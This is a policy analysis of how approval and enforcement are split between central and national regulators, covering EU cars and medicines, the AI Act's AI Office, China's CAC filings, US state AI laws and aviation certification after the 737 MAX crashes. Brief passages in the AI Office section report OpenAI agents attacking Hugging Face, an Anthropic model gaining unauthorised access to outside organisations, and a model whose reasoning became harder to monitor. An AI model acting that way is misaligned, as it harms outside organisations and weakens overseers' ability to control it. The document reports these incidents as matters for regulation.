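A carmaker can seek type approval from any EU member state, and once that state grants it, the other 26 must let the car in without reviewing it again. This saves a great deal of duplicate work. Each country has little reason to measure a car's braking distance itself, because the result would be the same in Portugal and Finland.

The weakness of the rules in force until 2020 was that only the authority that had approved a car could withdraw the approval. Another country could block a car that it considered a serious safety risk, but only for up to six months. The approving authority might earn fees from the manufacturer and sit in a country whose economy depended on the manufacturer's factories, while the exhaust affected people all over Europe.

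In 2007 the EU banned software that switches off emission controls, with some exceptions such as protecting the engine. In 2011 its Joint Research Centre reported that diesel cars produced far more nitrogen oxides on the road than the limits allowed in the laboratory. No national authority followed this up far enough to discover what Volkswagen was doing.

US researchers and regulators uncovered the fraud. Researchers at West Virginia University measured emissions from diesel cars driven on ordinary roads and reported the results in 2014. Californian and federal regulators then questioned Volkswagen for more than a year and threatened not to certify its next diesel models. The company admitted the fraud in September 2015. It had installed the software in about 11 million cars worldwide, roughly 8.5 million of them in Europe.

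The US federal regulator certified Volkswagen's cars for years without catching the fraud, so a central regulator would not necessarily have caught it earlier. US regulators were helped by outside testing on real roads and by Volkswagen's need for their permission for its next product. They also had less reason than German officials to protect the company.

A dispute about Fiat showed how badly the European system handled disagreement. German officials tested Fiat cars in 2016 and suspected that their software reduced emission controls after about 22 minutes, slightly longer than the official test, which lasted about 20. Italy had approved the cars and defended them. Germany could not cancel an Italian approval, so it turned to the Commission, which tried to mediate and then opened legal proceedings against Italy in May 2017. The cars remained on sale in the meantime. The Commission had also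 opened proceedings against Germany, Luxembourg, Spain and Britain for failing to penalise Volkswagen over cars they had approved.

Regulation 2018/858, which has applied since September 2020, left approval with the member states but gave the Commission new powers. The Commission can buy cars already on sale and test them itself. If it finds a breach or a serious risk, it can order restrictions or a recall across the EU. It can also fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per car, unless a member state has already penalised the same breach. This exception could make the fines less of a deterrent, because a government that wants to protect a manufacturer might impose a small penalty first.

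The Commission also reviews how national approval authorities do their work. A country that considers another's approval unlawful can refuse to recognise it. If the authority that granted the approval objects, the Commission decides who is right. A dispute like the one over Fiat should therefore end with a binding decision.

Every member state must now also test cars on the market, with at least one test for every 40,000 new vehicles registered the year before. A country with 2.8 million registrations must carry out at least 70 tests, including 14 that cover emissions. That is not many, but manufacturers can no longer assume that their cars won't be checked again. Separate rules added emissions tests on real roads, which are harder for software to detect than a fixed laboratory routine.

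The reform reduced the damage that a lenient authority can do, but manufacturers can still choose their approval authority, so they still have a reason to look for a lenient one.

### Which tasks belong at the centre

| System | Who assesses? | Who decides? | Who supervises afterwards? | Who can suspend in an emergency? | Who settles disputes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New medicines (central procedure) | Two national teams, then the EMA's committee | European Commission | National authorities and the EMA | The Commission across the EU; any member state on its own territory | The Commission, with the EMA's advice |
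| Other medicines (decentralised or mutual recognition) | The lead country's authority | Each country's authority | National authorities | Each country's authority; the Commission during an EU-wide review | Coordination group, then the Commission with the EMA's advice |
| Significant banks | National authority for the licence; joint team for supervision | ECB | Joint team led by the ECB | ECB; some powers, such as freezing payments, may be national | ECB's supervisory board and mediation panel |
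| Smaller banks | National authority | ECB for the licence; national authority for most other matters | National authority, overseen by the ECB | National authority; the ECB can take over or withdraw the licence | ECB |
| Cars | Testing organisation designated by a member state | The approval authority the manufacturer chose | National authorities, with checks by the Commission | Any member state on its own territory; the Commission across the EU | The Commission |

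Companies and governments can also take most of these decisions to court.

Scarce expertise is a reason to assess a product once, but the assessors don't all have to work for the central body. The EMA borrows most of its scientists from national authorities, which makes it dependent on a few strong ones. When Britain left the EU, the agency had to find new lead experts for more than 370 medicines, and it managed because other countries had people who could do the work. Few governments employ anyone who can test a frontier model well, so a central body for these models would probably need a larger permanent staff, relative to its workload, than the EMA has. It could add national experts as countries trained them.

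The number of products matters too. The ECB leaves small banks to national authorities partly because it could not get to know 2,000 of them. The EMA's committee, by contrast, recommended 114 medicines for approval in 2024. If analysts are right that about 30 AI models will exceed 10²⁶ operations by 2027, a central body could review all of them and would not need a threshold below which each country decides alone.

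Local knowledge is most useful for inspections and for noticing harm. A national supervisor can tell whether a bank's property loans are sound, and doctors are more likely to report a side effect to an authority that works in their language. Local knowledge adds much less to testing a frontier model, because the weights are the same in every country. National authorities would know more about what happens when hospitals, banks and schools use the model, and could collect incident reports for the central body. By testing the model in their own languages, they might also find weaknesses that English-speaking testers had missed.

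The strongest argument for moving decisions to the centre is that national authorities have an incentive to be lenient, especially when their country gets the jobs and tax revenue while others bear much of the harm. The best evidence comes from American banks that state and federal supervisors examine in turn. In a 2014 study, *Inconsistent Regulators*, Sumit Agarwal and three colleagues found that federal supervisors lowered these banks' ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors did. Since both examined the same banks, differences in the banks' quality can't easily explain the gap. A country that is home to one of Europe's few frontier developers would have the same incentive, so it shouldn't decide alone whether that developer's model may be released.

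A central body can also be lenient, especially if it wants the whole union to have successful AI companies. The safest protection is to let another body check its work and act on what it finds. European medicines law lets a single country stop a drug from being sold within its borders, but not approve it for the whole union. Car approval used to work almost the other way round. Any national authority could approve a car for the whole market, but only that authority could permanently withdraw the approval. If a mistake could be very harmful, it makes sense to require broad agreement to release a product and much less to pause it.

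However, a national pause would protect people less from an AI model than from a medicine. If Denmark blocked a model that was good at hacking, someone in Spain could still use it to attack a Danish hospital. Denmark should be able to block the model at home, but it would also need a central body that could suspend access across the EU within hours. Even that would not stop an attacker outside the EU.

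## Dividing work between central and national authorities: AI in the EU, China and the United States

The European Union puts one central body in charge of frontier models and leaves most of the products built on them to national authorities. In China, provincial offices check an AI service first, and then the central government decides. The United States has no settled arrangement. Three states have passed laws on frontier developers, Congress has not decided whether to override them, and in June the federal government took a model off the market without using any AI law.

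### The AI Office and the models

No developer needs the EU's approval to release a general-purpose model. Under the AI Act, a developer whose model crosses the compute threshold for systemic risk must notify the European Commission, keep technical records, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents, but it can release the model without waiting for a reply. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act with its latest changes marked, confirms that these duties also apply to foreign companies that put a model on the EU market.

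The AI Office supervises these models alone. A national authority that needs a model's documentation for its own work can ask the AI Office to request it, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

The AI Office is part of the Commission, which takes the formal decisions. This avoids the legal limit that stops the European Medicines Agency from approving drugs itself, but also puts the supervisor close to politics. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, has said the most important thing is to speed up the creation of Europe's own models, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. A commissioner with that goal may hesitate to restrict a European developer. The US Commerce Department has a similar conflict of interest.

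### Who supervises the products built on a model

The AI Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which is a product such as a chatbot or a CV-sorting tool. National authorities supervise most systems. Article 75 always made an exception for systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has widened it. The AI Office is now solely responsible for these systems, including those made by another company in the model developer's group. It is also responsible for AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The change took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

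National authorities remain responsible for some systems even if one company makes both the model and the system. These exceptions cover regulated products (such as medical devices), critical infrastructure, the courts, and certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions. The table applies the new rules to Alder, the invented developer.

| Product | Supervisor |
|---|---|
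| Alder's model | AI Office |
| Alder's own chatbot | AI Office |
| A CV-sorting tool that Alder makes | AI Office |
| A CV-sorting tool that an unrelated company builds on Alder's model | National authority |
| Alder's safety software for a power grid | National authority |
| A medical device that contains Alder's software | National authority |

The AI Office's exclusive power covers the companies that provide a system, not their customers. If a Spanish employer misuses Alder's CV-sorting tool, the Spanish authority deals with the employer and the AI Office with Alder. This makes sense because local officials are better placed to investigate a local employer, but if the employer and Alder are both at fault, the case will need two investigations.

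A national authority that suspects Alder of breaking the rules can send the AI Office a reasoned request to look into it. The AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will act. Before the AI Office bans or restricts a system in a country, it must notify that country's authority but does not need its consent.

The Omnibus also creates a limited form of pre-market certification. Some high-risk systems, mainly in biometrics, may need an outside assessment before sale. If the AI Office supervises the system, the developer will apply to the Commission, which will assign the assessment to a notified body and can withdraw it immediately if the work is poor. The developer still pays the notified body directly but no longer chooses it, whereas the maker of the PIP breast implants chose its own. This procedure does not cover the models themselves, and the rules for high-risk systems apply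 only from December 2027.

Centralising more of the work may have been partly a response to slow national governments. The Omnibus attributes some of the burden on companies to delays in setting up national supervision.

### From a question to a recall

Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act give the Commission a sequence of powers over general-purpose models.

Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can request the documents a developer must keep and any further information it needs to check compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of the fines for a false or incomplete answer.

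If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model after consulting a board of member states' representatives. It can also do this to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and demand access to the model, including its source code.

Under Article 93 of the Act, the Commission can ask a developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These are formally requests, but the Commission can fine a developer that refuses one. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer, which can end in binding promises.

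A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the AI Office. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send a "qualified alert", which gives the AI Office grounds to evaluate the model. The panel can also ask the Commission to obtain information the panel needs. It has no vote on whether a developer may release a model. The national experts on the EMA's committee, by contrast, give an opinion on every new drug in the central procedure before anyone can sell it.

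Oddly, the AI Office has stronger powers to investigate a chatbot than to investigate the model inside it. For the systems it supervises, the Omnibus lets officials enter business premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) compares these powers to those of competition regulators. Articles 91 to 93, which cover models, don't provide for such inspections. Inspections would be of limited use for American developers anyway, since most of the relevant staff and computers are outside the EU.

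The sequence could also be slow. A developer might spend weeks answering questions, then negotiate over access, then dispute the test results, while the model stayed on sale. Draft procedural rules would help by letting the Commission order interim measures when there is an urgent risk of serious damage, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*.

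### The first requests for information

The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information later that month. The lawyer Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the requests to 24 August, while Mondaq, which publishes law firms' articles, gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* quoted Virkkunen about the requests by 26 August.

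Virkkunen told reporters that about ten companies with the most advanced models had received questions about safety, and about 20 had received questions about copyright and training data. The Commission has confirmed a total of more than 30, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. Mondaq's article says that more than 30 companies received the copyright questions alone, but this is probably a mistake, because Virkkunen's figures for the two groups together add up to roughly that total. The Commission has not named all the recipients, but Virkkunen has confirmed that they include OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies.

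Article 101, which covers general-purpose models, sets the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million for a false answer about a model. Article 99(5) sets a lower maximum of €7.5 million or 1% for misleading answers about AI systems.

Article 91 requires model developers to supply the information requested in the letters, and Article 101 allows a fine if they do not. Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information", which may suggest that companies could ignore them. For AI systems, the Omnibus distinguishes between simple requests, which companies need not answer, and binding decisions, but Article 91 makes no such distinction for models.

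The safety questions covered how companies protect their models, whether outsiders evaluate the models and how companies monitor their use after release. The Commission also sent guidance on how an external evaluation should work. This guidance could matter more than the questions because, if developers follow it, the EU will have influenced pre-release testing without requiring developers to get approval. The copyright questions went to companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office.

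By 11 October the Commission was reviewing the replies, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), which notes that a request does not establish wrongdoing. A few days later, Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relayed a Euronews report linking the requests to the summer's hacking incidents. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents about the incidents, but the AI Office considered these documents insufficient.

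Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to incidents during internal tests, because it largely excludes research done before a model goes on the market. Virkkunen maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. If a company challenges a fine, the EU's courts may have to decide who is right.

No fine or restriction appears to have followed by early December. This is very slow compared with the US government's action against Fable, which came three days after the model's release. But the companies at least know which law the AI Office is using and what it wants from them, and they can challenge a fine in court.

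The Commission is preparing for long cases. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, describes draft rules under which six kinds of investigative step would each restart the five-year deadline for imposing a fine, up to a limit of ten years. Companies would see the AI Office's evidence only through outside advisers. Long deadlines suit copyright cases, where the evidence remains available, but they offer little protection against a dangerous model, because its developer may have replaced it several times before the case ends.

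### Whether the AI Office has the expertise

The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That is three or four people for each of the ten or so companies with the most advanced models, which may be enough to read their safety reports but is probably too few to repeat their tests. The Omnibus requires the AI Office to have adequate resources, subject to the normal budget procedure, so it does not guarantee any particular sum.

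When the AI Office supervises AI systems, it can appoint outside auditors and staff from national authorities, if those authorities agree. This resembles the EMA's network, but there is much less national expertise to draw on.

*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) reports that Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories. Officials inside a laboratory could have noticed a badly isolated test before it led to an attack, whereas a written request arrives weeks later. But the most important laboratories are in the United States, and the AI Act does not give the EU a right to station people there. The companies would have to agree, perhaps on terms like those Anthropic gave METR. The US government, which has already asked developers to keep models from British testers, might also object.

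Martino Lena doubts that access would be enough, because developers still decide for themselves what counts as safe and when to stop testing. One of her examples is OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra, a model it released in September. When the model refused a task in a test of dangerous abilities, OpenAI cautiously assumed that it could have done the task and counted the refusal as a success. In the same report, OpenAI disclosed that monitoring the model's reasoning had become harder and less reliable, but it released the model anyway.

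She wants the AI Office to publish a list of the points at which developers make such judgements and to require developers to explain each judgement. Officials could then compare companies and see which made unusual choices. This would cost much less than placing a team in every laboratory, but the AI Office would still need people capable of judging which choices were right.

### China: the province checks, Beijing decides

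China comes closest to requiring approval. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before offering the public a generative AI service able to influence opinion. The Chinese term for this filing, *bei'an*, means putting something on record, but in practice it works as permission because a company cannot lawfully open the service to the public until the CAC accepts the filing. Baidu, for example, opened its chatbot Ernie to selected testers in March 2023 but to everyone only at the end of August.

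The company applies to the CAC office in its province. It submits its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords, a set of test questions and a security assessment, which it can carry out itself or commission. Provincial officials check the documents and try out the service. If they are satisfied, they send the file to the central CAC, which does its own review and makes the decision. A company that builds an app on another company's filed model can usually register it with the provincial office alone.

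A technical standard from February 2024 sets out the tests in unusual detail. It lists 31 risks, and the company must prepare at least 2,000 questions that cover them. Testers draw at least 1,000 of these questions, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions. Other questions, on subjects such as Chinese history and the political system, are ones the model should answer, and it may refuse no more than 5% of them. This limit is meant to stop companies from making their models refuse everything sensitive. A national standard with a similar approach replaced the document in November 2025.

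Most of the 31 risks concern the content of a model's answers. They include undermining state power, harming the country's image, promoting separatism, discrimination, and breaches of privacy or copyright. The tests do not measure whether a model can break into computers by itself or help someone make a biological weapon, although a voluntary Chinese framework published in September 2025 covers such dangers. The pass mark would also be too lenient for them, because a chatbot can pass with 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000, and a model that explained how to make a pathogen more contagious that often would be extremely dangerous.

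China's filing system has handled far more products than a frontier regulator would. The CAC counted 302 filed services by the end of 2024, 238 of them filed that year, and more than 600 by late 2025. Sharing the work with the provinces makes this possible. It also gives the first review to local governments that want AI companies to succeed, and some Chinese cities have paid companies a bonus for completing the filing. The central decision limits the effect of a lenient review, because a province cannot put a service on the national market by itself.

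Developers get little explanation when their models fail. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the *Financial Times* in 2024 that its model had failed the first time for unclear reasons. The company asked its peers what to change and passed on the second attempt. The whole process took months. Vague refusals may suit a censor because they encourage companies to be more careful than the rules require, but they do not help engineers fix a safety problem.

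The filing requirement also applies only to services offered to the public in China. It does not cover research or a company's internal use, so it would not cover an incident like the attack on Hugging Face. Nor does it clearly cover a Chinese developer that publishes a model's weights for people abroad to download. China has the strongest pre-release check of the three, but built it mainly to control information.

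### The United States: state laws and a weak federal claim

American states can regulate AI developers unless federal law overrides state law (pre-emption). California's law has been in force since January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's take effect at the start of 2027. They mainly require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and Illinois adds audits from 2028. None of the three laws requires developers to prove that a model is safe before releasing it.

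New York is building the most substantial state institution, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust (DIGIT). It will oversee large frontier developers, which must register through an online portal by 1 January. The state can act against a company that does not register, but a spokesperson would not say how, according to The Paypers.

The governor has also opened a centre at Binghamton University that will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks. It has $55 million in donations and capital, more than five times the annual budget of CAISI, the federal testing centre, although the $55 million is not an annual budget. The centre will also need developers' cooperation to see models before release. Even so, a regulator with its own testers will find it easier to tell when a framework has no practical effect.

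The evidence from banks in the previous section suggested that home authorities tend to be lenient. California, home to OpenAI and Anthropic, only partly fits that pattern. It passed the first of these state laws, but its governor had vetoed a stricter bill a year earlier, and the law lets developers set their own safety thresholds.

Opponents of state AI laws have repeatedly tried to get Congress to override them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill, and an attempt to attach pre-emption to a defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Because a president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, Trump tried financial pressure in December 2025, directing the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states with AI laws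 that it considered onerous. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected, and by June 2026 the effort had stalled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

Two versions of pre-emption were competing in late 2026. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the first as part of a draft in June. For three years, it would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, while leaving states free to regulate what happens at or after deployment. In return, large developers would have been audited every six months, and CAISI would have received $300 million over three years, about ten times its current annual budget.

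The second version is Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the June draft. Lau and colleagues report that the rewrite would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one, so any state could still set stricter rules. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the start of December.

For example, the June draft would have given developers 15 days to report a serious incident, or 24 hours if lives were in immediate danger. New York allows 72 hours. If Congress set 15 days as a minimum standard, New York could keep its shorter deadline. It is unclear whether New York's rule would have lapsed under the June draft, because an incident can happen during development or after deployment. According to Saxena, however, Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of all three states.

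The line between development and deployment would cause other disputes. A state that could no longer require tests during training might forbid its hospitals from buying untested models. That would be a rule about use, but developers would have to run the tests anyway.

The reasons for reviewing frontier models centrally in Europe also favour a national rule in the United States. The case against the June draft was mostly about timing, because the draft would have stopped states from making new rules while the federal system was still being built. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) records opposition from consumer groups and the AFL-CIO, the main trade union federation. Trahan's approach is safer until a federal authority has proved it can do the job. It would leave developers with more than one set of rules, but the three existing laws are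 similar enough to make this bearable.

Any bill that has not passed by early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress. States may act before Congress does. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, so Congress could soon have more state laws to override.

### When authorities disagree

| | European Union | China | United States |
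|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the expertise? | A small central unit, the scientific panel and outside experts | Provincial and central internet regulators, mainly for checking content | CAISI and the National Security Agency; New York is building its own centre |
| Who can block a model? | The Commission, normally after release | The CAC, before a public service opens | The Commerce Department, on a doubtful legal basis; no state can refuse a model because it is unsafe |
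| Whose view prevails? | The Commission's on models | The central CAC's | Federal law, if Congress passes one that overrides the states |

A Chinese developer has the simplest position, because the central office's view prevails over the province's. A company that fails will usually change its model and try again, since suing the CAC is unlikely to help.

In the United States, a developer can usually satisfy every regulator by following the strictest rule. Suppose Alder discovers at noon on 1 March 2027 that its model has caused an incident covered by both New York and California law. It must tell New York by noon on 4 March and California by 16 March. If it has signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, it must also report to the AI Office within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. One early report, adapted to each form, would meet all these deadlines.

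That stops working when one authority forbids what another requires. If New York demanded details of a hacking test that federal officials had classified, Alder could not obey both governments. California's law reduces the problem by letting developers redact information to protect national security and letting the state accept a federal incident report that meets an equivalent or stricter standard. Other states could copy both provisions.

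In the EU, what a member state can do about an AI system depends on the product. If France bans a system that it supervises, other member states and the Commission have three months to object. If none of them objects, all other member states must also take appropriate action against the system. If any of them objects, the Commission normally decides within six months. For Alder's model or chatbot, France would have to persuade the AI Office to act.

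But a national authority may still be able to block the same product under another law. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks while it made changes. In January 2025 the same authority moved to block the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. The Omnibus leaves these privacy powers in place. A company with its European headquarters in Ireland now deals mainly with the Irish data protection authority, but authorities in other EU countries can still take urgent measures in their own territory for up to three months. Alder could therefore satisfy the AI Office and still lose access to Italian customers at short notice.

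## Getting one country's certificate accepted in another

When two EU countries disagree about a car or a medicine, the European Commission can settle it for both, but nobody can do that for Britain and the United States. If both countries required approval, a developer would have to pass two full reviews unless one government was willing to use the other's work. A government should decide how much of that work to use based on what it would have to accept without checking.

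### Five ways to use another country's work

Suppose an American authority is reviewing a model from Alder, the invented developer, and Alder also wants to sell it in Britain. The table lists the British authority's options from weakest to strongest. Each option requires more trust than the one above it.

| Option | What the British authority does | What it has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Shared test methods | Runs the same tests as the Americans, separately | The methods |
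| Joint testing | Tests the model with the Americans and pools the results | The American testers' skill and discretion |
| Reliance | Reads the American assessment, then makes its own decision | The honesty and completeness of the assessment |
| Validation | Checks selected points, then issues its own certificate | Everything it does not check |
| Mutual recognition | Accepts the American certificate as its own, and the Americans accept British ones | The whole American system, including its independence from companies and politicians |

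Governments often trust each other with one task but not another. The United States and the EU, for example, recognise each other's inspections of medicine factories but still approve drugs separately. They signed an agreement on inspections in 1998 but had to replace it in 2017 before it worked. The FDA assessed the inspectors of every member state and accepted the last of them in July 2019.

### How an aircraft certificate crosses a border

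Before an airline can register a new type of aircraft at home, its national authority normally has to approve the design. Airlines in dozens of countries may buy the same aircraft, and repeating the whole certification would take each authority years, so the authority in the country of design certifies the aircraft and the others validate its certificate under bilateral agreements.

Each agreement depends on a judgement about the other country's authority. Britain needed its own arrangements with the United States after it left the EU's aviation system. The procedures published by Britain's Civil Aviation Authority record a finding that the two countries' certification systems are "sufficiently equivalent or compatible in structure and performance".

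The FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) have set out their arrangement in much more detail. The rules are in EASA's *Technical Implementation Procedures*, and FAA's *US-EU Safety Agreement* page dates the current version to 10 June 2025. An American company with a new airliner could go through these steps:

1. The company applies to the FAA for a certificate and, through the FAA, asks EASA for validation. The two authorities can work at the same time and approve the aircraft at about the same time.
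2. The application lists the aircraft's novel features and any exemptions or special conditions. It also explains how the company will prove that the aircraft meets European rules as well as American ones.
3. EASA chooses the points it wants to examine. It may choose only from agreed categories, such as new technology, unusual uses of existing technology and a list of its particular safety concerns.
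4. The FAA checks everything else against EASA's rules, on EASA's behalf. It then states in writing that the aircraft complies, and EASA issues its own certificate.

The two sides therefore do not need identical rules. The FAA only has to be able to test against Europe's. An AI agreement could work the same way. American testers could check Alder's model against a British list of dangers, even if American law did not mention some of them.

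After certification, the amount of checking depends on the change.

| Change to a certified aircraft | What EASA does |
|---|---|
| Minor, or low-risk with no need for a new certificate | Accepts it without an application |
| Low-risk, but the certificate has to change | Issues a new certificate within 15 working days, without a technical review |
| Higher-risk, for example because it uses new technology or appreciably affects pilot training | May examine the points that make it higher-risk |

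These limits protect manufacturers from a slow or hostile second review. If EASA could review Boeing's aircraft with no limit on scope or time, it could delay them to help Airbus, Boeing's main rival, which is European. A European AI authority could be tempted to stall American models in the same way. The limits also save effort. In a joint statement, the FAA and EASA agreed to rely on each other more for low-risk projects so that they could concentrate on innovative ones.

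The drawback is that the FAA decides which category an American change belongs in. EASA must accept that decision for that project and can only raise doubts about it separately. If the FAA has misunderstood a system, it may classify a dangerous change as low-risk, and EASA's engineers may never look at it.

### How the 737 MAX got through

Boeing's 737 MAX was an update of an airliner that the FAA first certified in 1967. According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the FAA certified the first version of the MAX on 8 March 2017. EASA validated the certificate on 27 March.

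The new aircraft's larger engines tended to push its nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. The aircraft had two sensors measuring the angle of the wings to the airflow, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor failed, the software could force a normally flying aircraft into a dive.

MCAS became more dangerous during development. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Aircraft Certification Reform and Accountability Act Fact Sheet* (2020) says Boeing originally designed it to activate only in steep turns at high speed. Boeing then extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. Some FAA officials kept relying on the earlier description. Boeing also persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In 2021 the company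 admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the agency about the change to MCAS.

The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees authorized to act on its behalf. After the crashes, it asked an international panel to examine what had gone wrong. Bellamy (2019) reports that the panel included experts from the FAA and NASA, along with authorities from Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, Europe, Indonesia, Japan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates.

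According to AVweb's *Review Panel*, the panel concluded that delegation could be safe with enough FAA oversight, but that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge it independently. Shepardson and Freed (2019), in *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system*, report that the panel also found that the documents Boeing submitted never evaluated MCAS as a complete system. The panel found signs that Boeing had put "undue pressures" on some of the employees acting for the FAA, according to Insurance Journal's *Global Safety Regulators Fault U.S., 'Undue Pressure' from Boeing for 737 Max* (2019).

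On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. A third pilot, who happened to be in the cockpit, recognised the tail's movement and told the crew to switch off the electric motor causing it. They landed safely, but the captain did not mention in the maintenance log that they had switched off the motor. The next day the same aircraft took off with a different crew. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

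The FAA issued an emergency directive on 7 November telling pilots how to respond, but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In December an FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. On 10 March 2019 MCAS brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing 157 people.

### Who grounded the aircraft, and who let it fly again

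Aviation authorities normally wait for the country of design to act on a safety problem. This time most of them did not.

| Date in March 2019 | Authority | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March | China and Indonesia | Order their airlines to stop flying the MAX |
| 11 March | United States | The FAA tells other authorities that the MAX is still airworthy |
| 12 March | Singapore, Australia, Britain and the EU, among others | Ban the MAX from their airspace |
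| 13 March | Canada, then the United States | Ground the MAX |

The FAA waited for evidence that the two crashes were connected, and cited new satellite data and findings from the crash site when it grounded the aircraft on 13 March. But its earlier analysis had suggested that the aircraft was unusually dangerous. The other authorities grounded it sooner, with less information. They were able to because accepting an American certificate had never obliged them to let an aircraft keep flying. An agreement on AI models should likewise leave each country free to suspend a model that another has certified.

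EASA also refused to let the FAA decide alone when the aircraft was fit to fly again. In April 2019 it told the FAA that it would approve Boeing's changes itself and review the design more broadly. It also wanted a sufficient explanation of both crashes and adequate pilot training. Good Morning America reported that American, Canadian, Brazilian and European authorities still met in London in September 2020 to review the proposed training together.

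The FAA lifted its grounding order on 18 November 2020, and Brazil followed a week later. Canada and EASA both cleared the aircraft in January 2021, EASA on the 27th. China approved the changes in December 2021, but its airlines carried no passengers on the MAX until January 2023. The modified aircraft compares readings from both sensors, and MCAS can activate only once each time the sensors detect a steep angle.

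EASA's separate review delayed the 737 MAX's return to service in Europe until ten weeks after its return in the United States, and added a few safeguards. EASA and Canada, unlike the FAA, let pilots silence a distracting false stall warning by pulling a circuit breaker, and EASA barred the use of the autopilot for certain precision landings. These are modest differences for a second review of an aircraft that experts had already studied for 20 months. The review was probably more valuable for restoring confidence, since few Europeans would have accepted another assurance from the FAA alone.

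Congress changed the American system in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that can act without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve each manufacturer employee who acts on the FAA's behalf, and these employees have a right to talk to FAA staff. The Act penalises managers who pressure them. The FAA must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates approval of a critical system.

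Delegation continued after the Act because the FAA still lacks the staff to do all the work itself. Foreign authorities now have better reasons to trust an American certificate, but EASA seems to have remained more cautious. Sassofia (2026), an aviation training company, describes EASA's approach since the crashes as "trust but verify".

Both Boeing and the FAA maintained that the original certification had complied with the rules, and the House report treats this as evidence that the rules were inadequate. A foreign authority that accepts a certificate also accepts any gaps in the standard behind it. Because AI tests are immature, those gaps may be large.

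### Medicines: reviewing together or borrowing a review

Since 2019 the FDA has run Project Orbis, under which several countries review the same cancer drug at about the same time. The company sends its application to the FDA and to some or all of the partner countries, which include Australia, Brazil, Britain, Canada, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland. The reviewers discuss the evidence and can share and rely on each other's assessments, but each country makes its own decision.

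In the first year of Project Orbis, in which the FDA and regulators in other countries share the work of reviewing cancer drugs, the FDA took a median of 4.2 months to approve a drug and its partners took 4.4. The partners also received most applications within weeks of the FDA. Smaller countries often get drugs late because companies apply there last, so applying everywhere at about the same time probably helped more than sharing the work. However, Project Orbis handles selected drugs that look promising, so its speed may not carry over to contentious applications.

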